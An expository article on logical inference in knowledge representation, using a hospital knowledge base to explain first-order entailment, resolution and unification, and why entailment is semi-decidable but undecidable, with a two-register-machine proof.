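# Semi-decidability, decidability and tractability of logical inference in knowledge representation

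## What a knowledge base entails, and what it means to decide it

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to write down what a program should know about the world, in a form the program can reason with. A knowledge base (KB) is a finite set of sentences in a formal language, and logical inference works out what follows from them. How hard this is depends on the language. In first-order logic, the standard language for the purpose, a program can confirm every sentence that follows from a KB, but no program can recognise every sentence that does not follow. Inference in first-order logic is therefore semi-decidable, which means that some algorithm halts with yes on exactly the inputs whose answer is yes, and may run forever on the others. A problem is decidable when some algorithm halts on every input with the correct yes or no. It is tractable when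 some algorithm does so in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input.

A designer can restrict the language to make inference decidable, or restrict it further to make inference tractable, but each restriction removes something a KB author might want to write. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that this tradeoff underlies the differences among several representation languages of their time.

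### A knowledge base about a hospital

Suppose that a hospital keeps a KB of five sentences.

| | In English | In first-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada is allergic to penicillin. | Allergic(ada, penicillin) |
| 2 | Ben is allergic to penicillin or to aspirin (perhaps both). | Allergic(ben, penicillin) ∨ Allergic(ben, aspirin) |
| 3 | Nobody may take a drug that they are allergic to. | ∀x∀y (Allergic(x, y) → ¬MayTake(x, y)) |
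| 4 | Anyone with an allergy wears a red wristband. | ∀x ((∃y Allergic(x, y)) → Wristband(x)) |
| 5 | Everyone's doctor treats them. | ∀x Treats(doctorOf(x), x) |

The constants ada, ben, penicillin and aspirin each name a single object. Allergic, MayTake, Wristband and Treats are predicates. Wristband takes one argument and stands for a property, while the other three take two and stand for relations. The function symbol doctorOf forms a new name from an existing one, so doctorOf(ada) names Ada's doctor, doctorOf(doctorOf(ada)) names that doctor's doctor, and the nesting can continue without end. Terms are constants, variables and any expressions built from them with function symbols.

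A predicate with its terms filled in is an atomic formula, and so is an equation between two terms, such as ada = ben. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") build larger formulas from smaller ones, as do the quantifiers ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there is an x"). A formula is a sentence only if every variable in it is governed by a quantifier, so Wristband(x) by itself is not a sentence. Propositional logic has no terms or quantifiers, and its atoms are bare letters, as in p ∧ ¬(q ∨ r).

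Much of this machinery serves to record partial information. The sentence about Ben leaves open which drug he reacts to, and the wristband rule covers people whom the KB never names. Levesque and Brachman write that the expressive power of first-order logic determines "what can be left unsaid". They observe that mathematicians use the logic mainly to describe infinite collections, whereas knowledge representation usually deals with finite domains and uses it to cope with incomplete knowledge.

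### Interpretations

An interpretation gives the symbols their meaning. It consists of a domain D, which may be any non-empty set, and a mapping that assigns each constant a member of D, each n-place predicate a set of n-tuples from D, and each n-place function symbol a function from n-tuples of D to D. In their lecture slides *The Language of First-order Logic*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) stress how freely the domain can be chosen, with people, numbers, unicorns and "chunks of peanut butter" all allowed as members.

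Once the interpretation is fixed, the following rules make every sentence true or false:

- Allergic(ada, penicillin) is true when the pair of objects that the two constants name belongs to the set for Allergic. Other atomic sentences work the same way, and an equation is true when both sides name the same object.
- ¬α is true when α is false; α ∧ β when both parts are true; α ∨ β when at least one is; α → β when α is false or β is true.
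- ∀x α is true when α holds whichever member of D the variable x stands for, and ∃x α when α holds for at least one.

The following interpretation makes all five hospital sentences true. The domain contains Ada, Ben, a doctor called Cara, penicillin and aspirin, and each constant names the obvious object. Allergic holds of the pairs (Ada, penicillin) and (Ben, penicillin). MayTake holds of (Ada, aspirin) and (Ben, aspirin). Ada and Ben wear wristbands. The function doctorOf maps every object in the domain to Cara, and Cara treats every object. It is odd for Cara to be the doctor of herself and of a drug, but a function in first-order logic must have a value for every object, and nothing in the KB forbids these values. An author who wanted to address this could add a predicate Patient and restrict the sentence about doctors to patients.

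Under the rule for →, the sentence forbidding allergens is true of Ada and aspirin whether or not she may take it, because she has no aspirin allergy in this interpretation. The sentence prohibits some drugs but does not permit any. Brachman and Levesque advise reading α → β as "not α, or β", which makes readers less likely to infer that a drug is permitted just because the patient isn't allergic to it.

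### Entailment and its three outcomes

A KB entails a sentence α, written KB ⊨ α, when every interpretation that makes the whole KB true also makes α true. An interpretation that makes the KB true and α false is a countermodel, and one countermodel is enough to show that the KB does not entail α.

The definition covers every interpretation, even though the hospital has only one in mind, because a program has no access to what the staff mean by "Allergic". If the KB is true on the staff's own reading, then so is every sentence it entails, because their reading is one of those interpretations. However, background knowledge affects what the KB entails only if somebody writes it down. A nurse who knows that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin will keep it away from Ada, yet the five sentences do not entail that she is allergic to it. They also do not entail that Ada and Ben are two people, because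 both constants name the same person in some interpretations that satisfy the KB.

Put a sentence to a KB as a query, and there are three possible outcomes.

*The KB entails the query.* Wristband(ben) is an example. Every interpretation that makes the KB true makes Ben allergic to penicillin or to aspirin. Either way he has an allergy, so the wristband rule applies and he wears a wristband, although the KB does not determine which allergy he has. People find this kind of reasoning surprisingly hard. In a puzzle printed in University of Toronto Magazine, Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is not married. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is unmarried, Jack is looking at her, and if she is married, she is looking at George. More than 80 per cent of people get it wrong, usually by answering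 that it cannot be determined.

*The KB entails the negation of the query.* One such query is MayTake(ada, penicillin), since Ada's allergy and the rule against allergens together make it false in every interpretation that satisfies the KB.

*The KB entails neither the query nor its negation.* The query, Allergic(ben, aspirin), is false in the interpretation described above. If we exchange Ben's two drugs, so that he is allergic to aspirin and may take penicillin, all five sentences are still true, but the query is now true as well.

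"Not entailed" therefore differs from "false", because a sentence is true or false in one interpretation, whereas entailment depends on all the interpretations that satisfy the KB. A program that took every unentailed sentence to be false would conclude that Ben is not allergic to aspirin and that he is not allergic to penicillin. Together, these conclusions contradict what the hospital recorded about him.

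Real medical software has to make the same distinction. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, the documentation for an interface to patient records, assigns a predefined code to "no known allergies", while an empty response means that nobody asked. HL7's *International Patient Access*, a specification from a standards body for health data, likewise includes a sample record stating only that the patient has no known allergy. The closest equivalent in the hospital KB would be an extra sentence such as ∀y ¬Allergic(cara, y), although that is stronger, because a patient can have an allergy that nobody knows about.

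The three outcomes are mutually exclusive only if the KB is satisfiable, meaning that at least one interpretation makes all its sentences true. Suppose a clerk adds MayTake(ada, penicillin) to the five sentences. No interpretation then satisfies the KB, so no sentence has a countermodel, and the KB entails every sentence and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) presents this as the semantic counterpart of the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

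### What a representation system should report

Levesque and Brachman say that a system managing a KB should report Wristband(ben) even though the sentence appears nowhere in the KB. They picture the representation system as one component of a larger program, which consults it for information about the world. The component's job is to determine whether the truth of a sentence, stored or not, is implicit in the KB. The KB doesn't have to be correct. One of their examples is a program that represents the sky as yellow, and they remark that "belief" might be a better word than "knowledge".

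A system cannot store all the consequences in advance, because the sentence about doctors alone yields Treats(doctorOf(ada), ada), then Treats(doctorOf(doctorOf(ada)), doctorOf(ada)), and so on forever. Searching the stored records for a matching object can also miss consequences. In *Krypton*, a 1983 account of an experimental system of that name, Brachman, Fikes and Levesque imagine a KB in which Farmer Jones owns only cows and at least one of his animals has got into the field. It follows that there is a cow in the field, but no record represents that cow.

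Krypton's designers accordingly defined a KB by the operations a user can perform on it. Tell adds a sentence, and Ask takes a sentence and returns yes, no or unknown, matching the three outcomes above. The definition does not specify how the program stores anything. *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) takes the same approach, starting from a system that accepts facts and questions in full first-order logic.

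W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026), a draft standard for publishing data on the web as three-part statements, defines entailment as above but does not impose the duty that Levesque and Brachman attach to it. Under the draft, no application has to draw an inference merely because it is valid. Entailment determines which inferences are safe, and a program that draws none of them still conforms. Decidability and tractability become pressing only for someone who wants to be able to count on getting every entailed answer.

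### One question in three forms

Entailment can be restated in two other ways. Write K for the five hospital sentences joined by ∧. The following statements are equivalent:

- KB ⊨ α.
- K → α is valid, meaning true in every interpretation.
- The KB together with ¬α is unsatisfiable, meaning that no interpretation makes all of those sentences true.

These statements are equivalent because each is true exactly when there is no countermodel, an interpretation in which the KB is true and α is false. By the rule for →, countermodels are exactly the interpretations in which K → α is false. By the rule for ¬, they are exactly the interpretations that satisfy both the KB and ¬α. The version with K needs a finite KB, because a sentence cannot be infinitely long.

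Levesque and Brachman use the second form to turn question answering into theorem proving. The third form suggests assuming the opposite of the conclusion and looking for a contradiction. For example, if Ben wears no wristband, then by the wristband rule he has no allergies, which contradicts the record that he has at least one.

The third form also shows that an Ask operation needs two satisfiability tests to distinguish between its possible answers.

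| KB with ¬α | KB with α | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | yes | Wristband(ben) |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | no | MayTake(ada, penicillin) |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | unknown | Allergic(ben, aspirin) |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | the KB contradicts itself | any query, after the clerk's addition |

### Deciding and proving

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about every input of some kind. For entailment, the input is a KB and a sentence α, both in a given language, and the question is whether KB ⊨ α. The difficulty lies in finding one method that works for every such input. For a single KB and query, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody can tell which. "No" is a weaker answer here than in Krypton, because it covers every case in which α is not entailed, including those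 where Ask would return "unknown".

The method has to be an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the traditional definition, a finite number of exact instructions that produce the result in finitely many steps and that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without any insight. Computer scientists often use the term more loosely, for procedures that follow exact instructions but may never finish on some inputs. Semi-decidability relies on this looser sense, whereas a decision procedure must always finish.

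In their 1928 logic textbook, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called finding a decision procedure for first-order logic the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected it to be solved. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists.

The definition of entailment does not provide an algorithm, since nobody can inspect every interpretation. A proof procedure instead works on the sentences themselves. It starts from the KB and applies fixed rules that depend only on the sentences' form, such as the rule that derives β from α and α → β. A proof is a finite record of these steps, and anyone can check it line by line.

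An inference procedure is sound if the KB entails everything the procedure derives, and complete if the procedure derives everything the KB entails. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A procedure that only repeats the stored sentences is sound, but it does not derive Wristband(ben). One that derives every sentence is complete, but it is useless because it also derives sentences the KB does not entail. A procedure with both properties may still not be a decision procedure, because neither property requires it to stop when a sentence is not entailed. It will eventually find a proof of Wristband(ben), which the KB entails. It will never find a proof of Allergic(ben, aspirin), which the KB does not entail, and it may search forever.

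## Why every entailed sentence can eventually be proved

A set is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts and answers yes for exactly its members. For entailment, the set consists of all pairs of a KB and a sentence that the KB entails.

Logicians often use the equivalent notion of recursive (or computable) enumerability. S is recursively enumerable when some algorithm lists exactly its members, each after finitely many steps. Such an algorithm gives a semi-decision procedure, which runs the algorithm and accepts an input if it appears in the list. Conversely, a semi-decision procedure can be used to list S, but not by testing inputs one at a time, because it might never finish with one input and so never reach the next. The online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses the standard remedy, which is to run the procedure at stage k on the first k inputs for k steps each and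 list those it has accepted. If the procedure accepts the fifth input after 900 steps, that input appears at stage 900.

Every decidable set is semi-decidable, but a semi-decidable set is decidable only if its complement is also semi-decidable. In that case, a program can alternate between the algorithms for the set and its complement, one step at a time, and one of them must halt. So if some procedure recognised every sentence that a KB does not entail, entailment would be decidable.

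### From a finite proof to a search for it

Entailment is semi-decidable because every sentence α that a KB entails has a finite proof from the KB, using a fixed set of axioms and rules. Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand each proved a first version of this result, the completeness theorem, in their doctoral dissertations around 1930, as *Logic and Logic Programming* recounts. The theorem is not obvious, because entailment concerns every interpretation, including those with infinite domains, whereas a proof is a finite text.

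Jeřábek and Novák (2024), in *Mathematical Logic*, prove it by showing that a sentence with no proof has a countermodel. Suppose that α has no proof from the KB. Then no contradiction follows by the rules from the KB together with ¬α, since such a derivation would convert into a proof of α. The next step is to enlarge this set of sentences while keeping it free of contradiction:

1. For every formula φ(x), add a new constant c and the sentence ∃x φ(x) → φ(c), so that whatever the set says exists has a name. Repeat this for the formulas that contain the new constants.
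2. Add further sentences until the set contains, for each sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation.

The enlarged set determines an interpretation whose domain consists of the variable-free terms of the language, with two terms counting as one object when the set contains the equation between them. A predicate holds of some terms exactly when the set contains the matching atomic sentence. Induction on the structure of sentences then shows that a sentence is true in this interpretation exactly when it belongs to the set. The KB is therefore true and α is false, so the KB does not entail α.

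Given the theorem, a simple program can confirm any entailed sentence α. A finite KB needs only a finite alphabet, since digits can number the variables. The program lists all strings of length 1, then all strings of length 2, and so on, checking whether each is a proof of α. A proof of α is a sequence of lines ending in α, where every line is a logical axiom, a sentence of the KB or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Each check takes finitely many steps, so if the KB entails α, the program eventually reaches a proof and halts with yes. Soundness ensures that it halts with yes only if the KB entails α.

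This program is too slow to use in practice. An alphabet of 30 symbols yields about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of length 100, and most formal proofs are longer than that.

Extending the same search to look for a proof of ¬α as well does not guarantee a "no" when α is not entailed, because the KB may entail neither sentence, as with the query about Ben's aspirin allergy. Norrish (2025), in *Computability and Incompleteness*, gives the example of ∀x R(x, x). Neither this sentence nor its negation is valid, so the program would search forever.

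### Reducing first-order logic to propositional logic

Automated theorem provers grew out of a more structured method. Consider a KB of two sentences:

- P(a)
- ∀x (P(x) → P(f(x)))

Robinson (1965), in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*, used the same pair with Q in place of P. He read it as the part of Peano's axioms stating that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of a natural number is a natural number. Under this reading, the query P(f(f(a))) is the statement that 2 is a natural number.

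To look for a contradiction, the method first adds the negated query, ¬P(f(f(a))), to the KB.

Next it removes existential quantifiers. This KB has none, but the hospital's sentences illustrate the step. The program first moves negations inward and quantifiers to the front, which turns some existential quantifiers into universal ones. The wristband rule, for instance, becomes ∀x∀y (Allergic(x, y) → Wristband(x)). The program then eliminates any remaining existential quantifiers by introducing new function symbols or constants. Suppose the hospital had recorded only that everyone has somebody who treats them, ∀x∃y Treats(y, x). The person who treats x may depend on x, so the program writes ∀x Treats(g(x), x), where g is a new function symbol. The hospital's own sentence about doctors is the same except for the function's name. The stronger claim that one person treats everybody, ∃y∀x Treats(y,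 x), needs only a new constant c and becomes ∀x Treats(c, x). These new symbols are called Skolem functions and Skolem constants, after the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem.

Skolemization changes a sentence's meaning. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Resolution*, point out that ∃x P(x) is not equivalent to P(a), since P may hold only of objects that a does not name. But Skolemization preserves satisfiability, which is all the method tests. If an interpretation makes ∀x∃y Treats(y, x) true, we can choose one suitable y for each x and let g map x to it. Conversely, any interpretation that makes the Skolemized sentence true also makes the original true.

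Only universal quantifiers are left, so the program can drop them and substitute terms for the variables. The terms come from the Herbrand universe, the set of all variable-free terms built from the constants and function symbols in the sentences. (If the sentences contain no constant, the program adds one.) Here the universe is a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on. Substituting these terms for x in the rule gives infinitely many ground instances, starting with P(a) → P(f(a)) and P(f(a)) → P(f(f(a))). Since the instances contain no variables, the program can treat P(a), P(f(a)) and the other atoms as propositional letters and test any finite collection of instances with a truth table.

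Herbrand's theorem states that a set of universally quantified sentences is unsatisfiable if and only if some finite set of its ground instances is propositionally unsatisfiable. The "if" direction is easy. The sentences entail their instances, so if the instances cannot all be true, the sentences cannot all be true either.

For the other direction, *Herbrand's Theorem and Ground Resolution* (Worrell, 2024) and the lecture slides *Herbrand Theory* start from any interpretation that makes the sentences true and construct another whose domain is the Herbrand universe. In the new interpretation, each term names itself, and a predicate holds of some terms exactly when it held of the objects those terms named in the original. A universal sentence that was true of every object was true of the named ones, so it is still true. Such an interpretation amounts to a choice of truth value for every ground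 atom. The sentences are therefore satisfiable exactly when a single choice of truth values makes all their ground instances true. Worrell's proof leaves out equality, which a prover can handle by adding axioms for it or by using a special rule.

There may still be infinitely many ground instances, and a program can test only finitely many at a time. However, by the compactness theorem for propositional logic, every unsatisfiable set of formulas has an unsatisfiable finite subset.

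To see why, suppose we list the atoms and choose their truth values one by one. The possible choices form a tree with two branches at each atom. We abandon a branch as soon as its values make some formula in the set false. An infinite branch would give every atom a value without making any formula false, so it would satisfy the whole set. If the set is unsatisfiable, every branch therefore ends. The tree must then be finite, because if it were infinite, at least one of the two subtrees below the root would be infinite, as would at least one of the two below that, and following the infinite subtrees down would trace an infinite branch. A finite tree has finitely many abandoned branches, and taking one falsified formula from each gives a finite unsatisfiable set. Jeřábek and Novák reach the same theorem from completeness, since a proof of a contradiction has finitely many lines and so uses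 finitely many formulas.

For the query P(f(f(a))), the tree has four branches.

| Values chosen | Formula they make false |
|---|---|
| P(a) false | P(a) |
| P(a) true, P(f(a)) false | P(a) → P(f(a)) |
| P(a) and P(f(a)) true, P(f(f(a))) false | P(f(a)) → P(f(f(a))) |
| all three true | ¬P(f(f(a))) |

Two instances of the rule are therefore enough to prove the query. Because this number is not known in advance, the program lists the ground instances in some fixed order and tests the first one, then the first two, then the first three, and halts when a test finds no satisfying assignment. *Herbrand Theory* presents this loop as Gilmore's algorithm, after Paul Gilmore, who programmed a version of it around 1960.

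If the query is instead P(b), where b is a constant that does not occur in the KB, the program adds ¬P(b), and the Herbrand universe gains b, f(b), f(f(b)) and so on. Every ground instance is true if we make P true of every term built from a and false of every term built from b. Each finite set that the program tests is therefore satisfiable, so the loop never ends.

A person sees at once that nothing in the KB connects b with a. A countermodel needs only two objects, 0 and 1, where a denotes 0, b denotes 1, f maps each object to itself, and P holds only of 0. Gilmore's algorithm cannot find this countermodel because it searches only for contradictions. We could also search finite interpretations in parallel, which would produce a "no" for P(b). But Worrell notes that some satisfiable formulas are true only in infinite structures, which this search would miss.

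### Resolution and unification

Gilmore's program, running on an IBM 704 computer, failed to solve one small test problem in 21 minutes. With Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam's better way of testing ground instances, the same problem took 30 minutes by hand. But both methods generated instances level by level, without regard to which were useful, and the levels grow very fast. Robinson gives an example with two formulas in which the search would have to include terms nested five deep, of which there are more than 10⁶⁰. His resolution rule settles that example in one step, because comparing the formulas shows which substitutions are useful.

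Resolution works on clauses, which are sets of literals joined by "or". A literal is an atomic formula or its negation, and the variables in a clause are implicitly universally quantified. The rule P(x) → P(f(x)) becomes the clause ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)). When clauses contain no variables, resolution infers C ∨ D from C ∨ p and D ∨ ¬p. This is sound because if p is true then D must be true, and if p is false then C must be true.

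If the two atoms contain variables, they may need a substitution that makes them identical before they can cancel. Such a substitution is called a unifier. The unification algorithm looks for one by comparing the atoms from left to right until they differ, replacing a variable to remove the difference, and repeating until the atoms agree. For example, P(f(x)) and P(f(f(a))) first differ where one has x and the other has f(a), and substituting f(a) for x makes them match. The algorithm fails if neither of the differing parts is a variable, or if the variable occurs inside the term that would replace it, as with x and f(x). It always halts, because each substitution eliminates a variable.

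The proof of P(f(f(a))) now takes three steps.

| | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(a) | KB |
| 2 | ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)) | KB |
| 3 | ¬P(f(f(a))) | negated query |
| 4 | ¬P(f(a)) | 2 and 3, with f(a) for x |
| 5 | ¬P(a) | 2 and 4, with a for x |
| 6 | the empty clause | 1 and 5 |

The empty clause has no literal that could make it true, so it is false in every interpretation. Deriving it therefore shows that clauses 1 to 3 are unsatisfiable. The proof uses the same two instances of the rule as the truth-value tree, but here unification supplied them.

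Unification should also keep the substitution as general as possible. Suppose we resolve the rule with a copy of itself, ¬P(y) ∨ P(f(y)), by unifying P(f(x)) with P(y). Substituting f(x) for y gives ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(f(x))), which takes two steps along the chain from any starting point. Substituting a for x and f(a) for y also unifies the atoms, but the result, ¬P(a) ∨ P(f(f(a))), applies only to the starting point a. The unification algorithm returns a most general unifier, one from which every other unifier follows by further substitution. Robinson proved that, with most general unifiers, any clause obtained by first substituting ground terms and then resolving is an instance of a clause obtained by resolving directly. Working with variables therefore loses no proofs, and Herbrand's theorem carries over: a finite set of clauses is unsatisfiable exactly when resolution can derive the empty clause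 from it.

For this to hold in general, the rule must be able to cancel several literals of a clause at once when one substitution makes them identical. For example, the clauses P(x) ∨ P(y) and ¬P(u) ∨ ¬P(v) contradict each other, but cancelling one literal from each always leaves two literals, so the empty clause never appears. Robinson's rule merges P(x) with P(y) and ¬P(u) with ¬P(v), then cancels all four literals to produce the empty clause.

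Resolution is complete only for refutation. Brachman and Levesque give the example of ¬p, which entails ¬p ∨ ¬q, although resolution cannot derive that clause from ¬p. Query answering still works, because the program can negate ¬p ∨ ¬q, which gives the clauses p and q, and then resolve p with ¬p.

### Why the search has to be fair

Even if a derivation exists, a program may not find it. Suppose a program always resolves its newest clause with the rule. From P(a) it derives P(f(a)), then P(f(f(a))), then P(f(f(f(a)))), and so on. It derives the query, P(f(f(a))), after two steps, but it never resolves it with clause 3. It therefore never reaches the contradiction and runs forever, even though the KB entails the query.

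The remedy is fairness, which the lecture notes *A Resolution Prover* define as the requirement that the program eventually carry out any inference that remains possible forever because its premises are never deleted. The program can ensure this by keeping the waiting clauses in a queue and taking the oldest first. Bonacina and Hsiang divide the completeness of a theorem prover into two parts, complete inference rules and a fair search plan. They observe that searching the whole space is fair but "grossly inefficient", so the difficulty is combining fairness with efficiency.

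Some plausible rules for choosing the next clause are unfair. A program that always chooses a clause with the fewest literals could spend forever on P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and their successors, which have one literal each. Choosing a clause with the fewest symbols is fair, provided that the program discards duplicates. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many clauses of a given length, not counting those that differ only in variable names, so the program eventually reaches every clause.

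A fair search eventually finds a proof of any entailed sentence, but we cannot compute a limit on how long it will take from the KB and the query. If we could, we could run the search up to that limit and answer no if it had found no proof, which would make entailment decidable. *The CNF Saturation Procedure* describes resolution as complete in theory and incomplete in practice, because the guarantee assumes unlimited time and memory.

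A program can avoid some infinite runs by using at least one clause descended from the negated query in every step. Brachman and Levesque suggest this restriction because a KB is usually satisfiable on its own. With the query P(b), the restricted program stops immediately, because ¬P(b) unifies with neither P(a) nor P(f(x)). But the restriction does not help with another of their examples, a KB containing only the rule LessThan(succ(x), y) → LessThan(x, y), where succ stands for "successor". The query LessThan(0, 0) does not follow, yet working backwards from it leads to LessThan(1, 0), LessThan(2, 0) and so on.

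Robinson's purity principle handles both cases by letting a program delete any clause containing a literal that cannot cancel against a literal in another clause. For the query P(b), the program deletes ¬P(b). No clause other than the rule then contains a negated P, so the program can delete the rule, and then P(a). This leaves the empty set of clauses, which is satisfiable, so the program can report that the KB does not entail P(b). Other deletion principles settle further cases, but Robinson notes that, by Church's theorem, every correct refutation procedure runs forever on some inputs.

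## Why no procedure can recognise every sentence that is not entailed

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no algorithm decides, for every KB and sentence of first-order logic, whether the KB entails the sentence. Proof search eventually confirms entailment whenever it holds. If another algorithm halted on exactly those pairs in which the KB does not entail the sentence, running it in parallel with proof search would decide entailment, so no such algorithm exists.

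Church, in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), started from a system of arithmetic whose decision problem he could show to be unsolvable. The system had only finitely many additional axioms, so he could join them by ∧ and make them the premise of an implication. This turned questions about arithmetic into questions about pure logic. Turing (1936) instead used logical formulas to describe how a computing machine works. Büchi, in *Turing-Machines and the Entscheidungsproblem* (1962), considered Turing's route more direct than Church's but still "rather involved", and later authors shortened it by choosing simpler machines. The proof below uses machines with two counters, as do the lecture notes *Undecidability of First Order Logic* (2015).

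### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable, since we can run the program and answer yes if it stops.

To see that it is undecidable, suppose that some program H decides it. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always halts, and it answers yes exactly when p halts on x. The text of a program can itself be an input, so we could use H to write another program, D, which does the following with any program text p:

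1. Run H to find out whether p halts on its own text.
2. If H answers yes, loop forever.
3. If H answers no, halt.

D can take its own text as input. If D then halts, H returned no, which means that D does not halt. If D loops forever, H returned yes, which means that D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

This is a diagonal argument. It uses an infinite table with a row for every program and a column for every program text, where each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. D differs from each program in the table in whether it halts on that program's own text, so D cannot have a row. Since every program has a row, D cannot be a program.

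### Two registers are enough

A two-register machine stores two natural numbers, X and Y, with no upper limit on either. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, each of which does one of two things to one of the registers:

- add 1 to the register and go to the next instruction;
- if the register contains 0, jump to a stated instruction, and otherwise subtract 1 and go to the next instruction.

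The machine starts at instruction 0 with both registers at 0, and it halts when it reaches the last instruction.

In *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"* (1961), Minsky proved that two registers can simulate any Turing machine, a machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. If the tape holds only 0s and 1s, its contents form a binary number k. When the machine is reading digit x, the simulation stores 2ᵏ · 3^(2ˣ) in one register and uses the other for working. Moving from digit x to digit x + 1 doubles the exponent of 3. To do this, the program replaces every factor of 3 with a 5, and then every factor of 5 with a 9. To multiply the number in one register by 5, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from that register and adds 5 to the other until the first reaches 0, then copies the result back. The simulation is extremely slow, but it halts if and only if the original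 machine does.

Minsky's machine needs its input in this coded form. For any particular input, we can start the program with enough "add 1" instructions to build the code from zero. An algorithm that decided halting for two-register machines would therefore decide the general halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

### Writing a machine as a knowledge base

The translation into logic uses a constant 0, a function symbol s for "successor", and one two-place predicate for each instruction. The number 2 is written s(s(0)). S1(x, y) means that the machine reaches instruction 1 with x in register X and y in register Y.

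Here is a complete program with three working instructions, together with its KB.

| | Instruction | Sentences in the KB |
|---|---|---|
| start | both registers contain 0 | S0(0, 0) |
| 0 | add 1 to X | ∀x∀y (S0(x, y) → S1(s(x), y)) |
| 1 | if X is 0, go to 3; otherwise subtract 1 from X | ∀y (S1(0, y) → S3(0, y)) and ∀x∀y (S1(s(x), y) → S2(x, y)) |
| 2 | if Y is 0, go to 1; otherwise subtract 1 from Y | ∀x (S2(x, 0) → S1(x, 0)) and ∀x∀y (S2(x, s(y)) → S3(x, y)) |
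| 3 | halt | none |

The query is ∃x∃y S3(x, y), which asks whether the machine ever reaches its halting instruction. This machine does so after four steps, and the KB yields one atom for each stage of the run:

S0(0, 0), S1(s(0), 0), S2(0, 0), S1(0, 0), S3(0, 0).

The same translation works for every two-register machine, and the KB entails the query exactly when the machine halts. The proof has two directions.

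*If the machine halts, the KB entails the query.* The KB contains the atom for the start of the run. Whenever the KB entails the atom for one stage, the rule for the current instruction yields the atom for the next. By induction, the KB entails the atom for the final stage, and the query follows from that atom.

*If the machine never halts, the KB does not entail the query.* The run provides a countermodel. Its domain is the natural numbers, 0 and s have their usual meanings, and the predicate for each instruction holds of exactly those pairs of numbers that the registers contain when the run reaches that instruction. The starting atom is true. Every rule is also true, because if the run reaches the situation in the rule's premise, the machine's next step takes it to the situation in the conclusion. The run never reaches the halting instruction, so the halting predicate holds of nothing and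 the query is false.

A program with two working instructions shows what such a countermodel looks like. Instruction 0 adds 1 to X. Instruction 1 jumps back to 0 if Y is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 from Y and continues to instruction 2, which halts. Nothing ever increases Y, so the machine keeps adding to X forever. Its KB is:

- S0(0, 0)
- ∀x∀y (S0(x, y) → S1(s(x), y))
- ∀x (S1(x, 0) → S0(x, 0))
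- ∀x∀y (S1(x, s(y)) → S2(x, y))

In the countermodel, S0 holds of (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on, S1 holds of the same pairs except (0, 0), and S2 holds of nothing. All four sentences are true, and ∃x∃y S2(x, y) is false.

These KBs have interpretations in which the halting predicate holds of every pair, and others in which 0 is its own successor. This is not a problem, because the derivation from a halting run is valid in all interpretations, and for a run that never halts, one countermodel is enough. The lecture slides *First-Order Logic* use machines that can test whether two registers are equal, so the KB needs extra sentences stating that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. Without them, the KB could not entail that two registers differ, and the derivation could not continue past the test.

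A program can carry out the translation, so if an algorithm decided entailment, we could use it to decide whether any given two-register machine halts, which is impossible. Turing's proof has the same two directions, but it needs predicates for the symbol on each square at each moment, the square the machine is scanning and the machine's internal state.

Entailment can be undecidable even for a single fixed KB. Minsky's construction also gives a universal two-register machine, which can imitate any other machine when X starts with a suitable code number. The KB consists of the rules for this universal machine, without the starting atom. Each query has the form S0(n, 0) → ∃x∃y Sh(x, y), where n is the term for the code number and Sh is the halting predicate. No algorithm decides which of these queries the KB entails.

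### What a failed proof search establishes

Since proof search confirms every entailment, a procedure that confirmed every non-entailment would make entailment decidable, which contradicts the theorem. A procedure can still confirm some non-entailments, for example by applying Robinson's purity principle. But if all its "no" answers are correct, it must miss infinitely many cases, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could store those in a table and so obtain a procedure that confirmed them all.

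In 1927 John von Neumann observed that generating provable formulas can show that many formulas are provable, but can never show that a formula is not provable. Börger, Grädel and Gurevich quote this observation in *The Classical Decision Problem*. Von Neumann believed that the general problem was undecidable but admitted that he had no idea how to prove it.

The theorem also limits the Ask operation. Proof search can confirm "yes" by proving the query and "no" by proving its negation, but no program can confirm "unknown" in every case. A program that gives up after an hour should therefore not report "unknown", because that would mean the KB entails neither the query nor its negation, which the program has not established.

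If a program calculates a time limit from its input and answers no when time runs out, it will be wrong about some entailed sentences, however long the limit. For every computable function f, there is a KB and an entailed sentence, with some number n of symbols between them, whose shortest proof has more than f(n) symbols. Otherwise, a program could decide entailment by checking every proof of up to f(n) symbols and answering no if none worked. This is true even if f(n) is 2ⁿ, or a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below.

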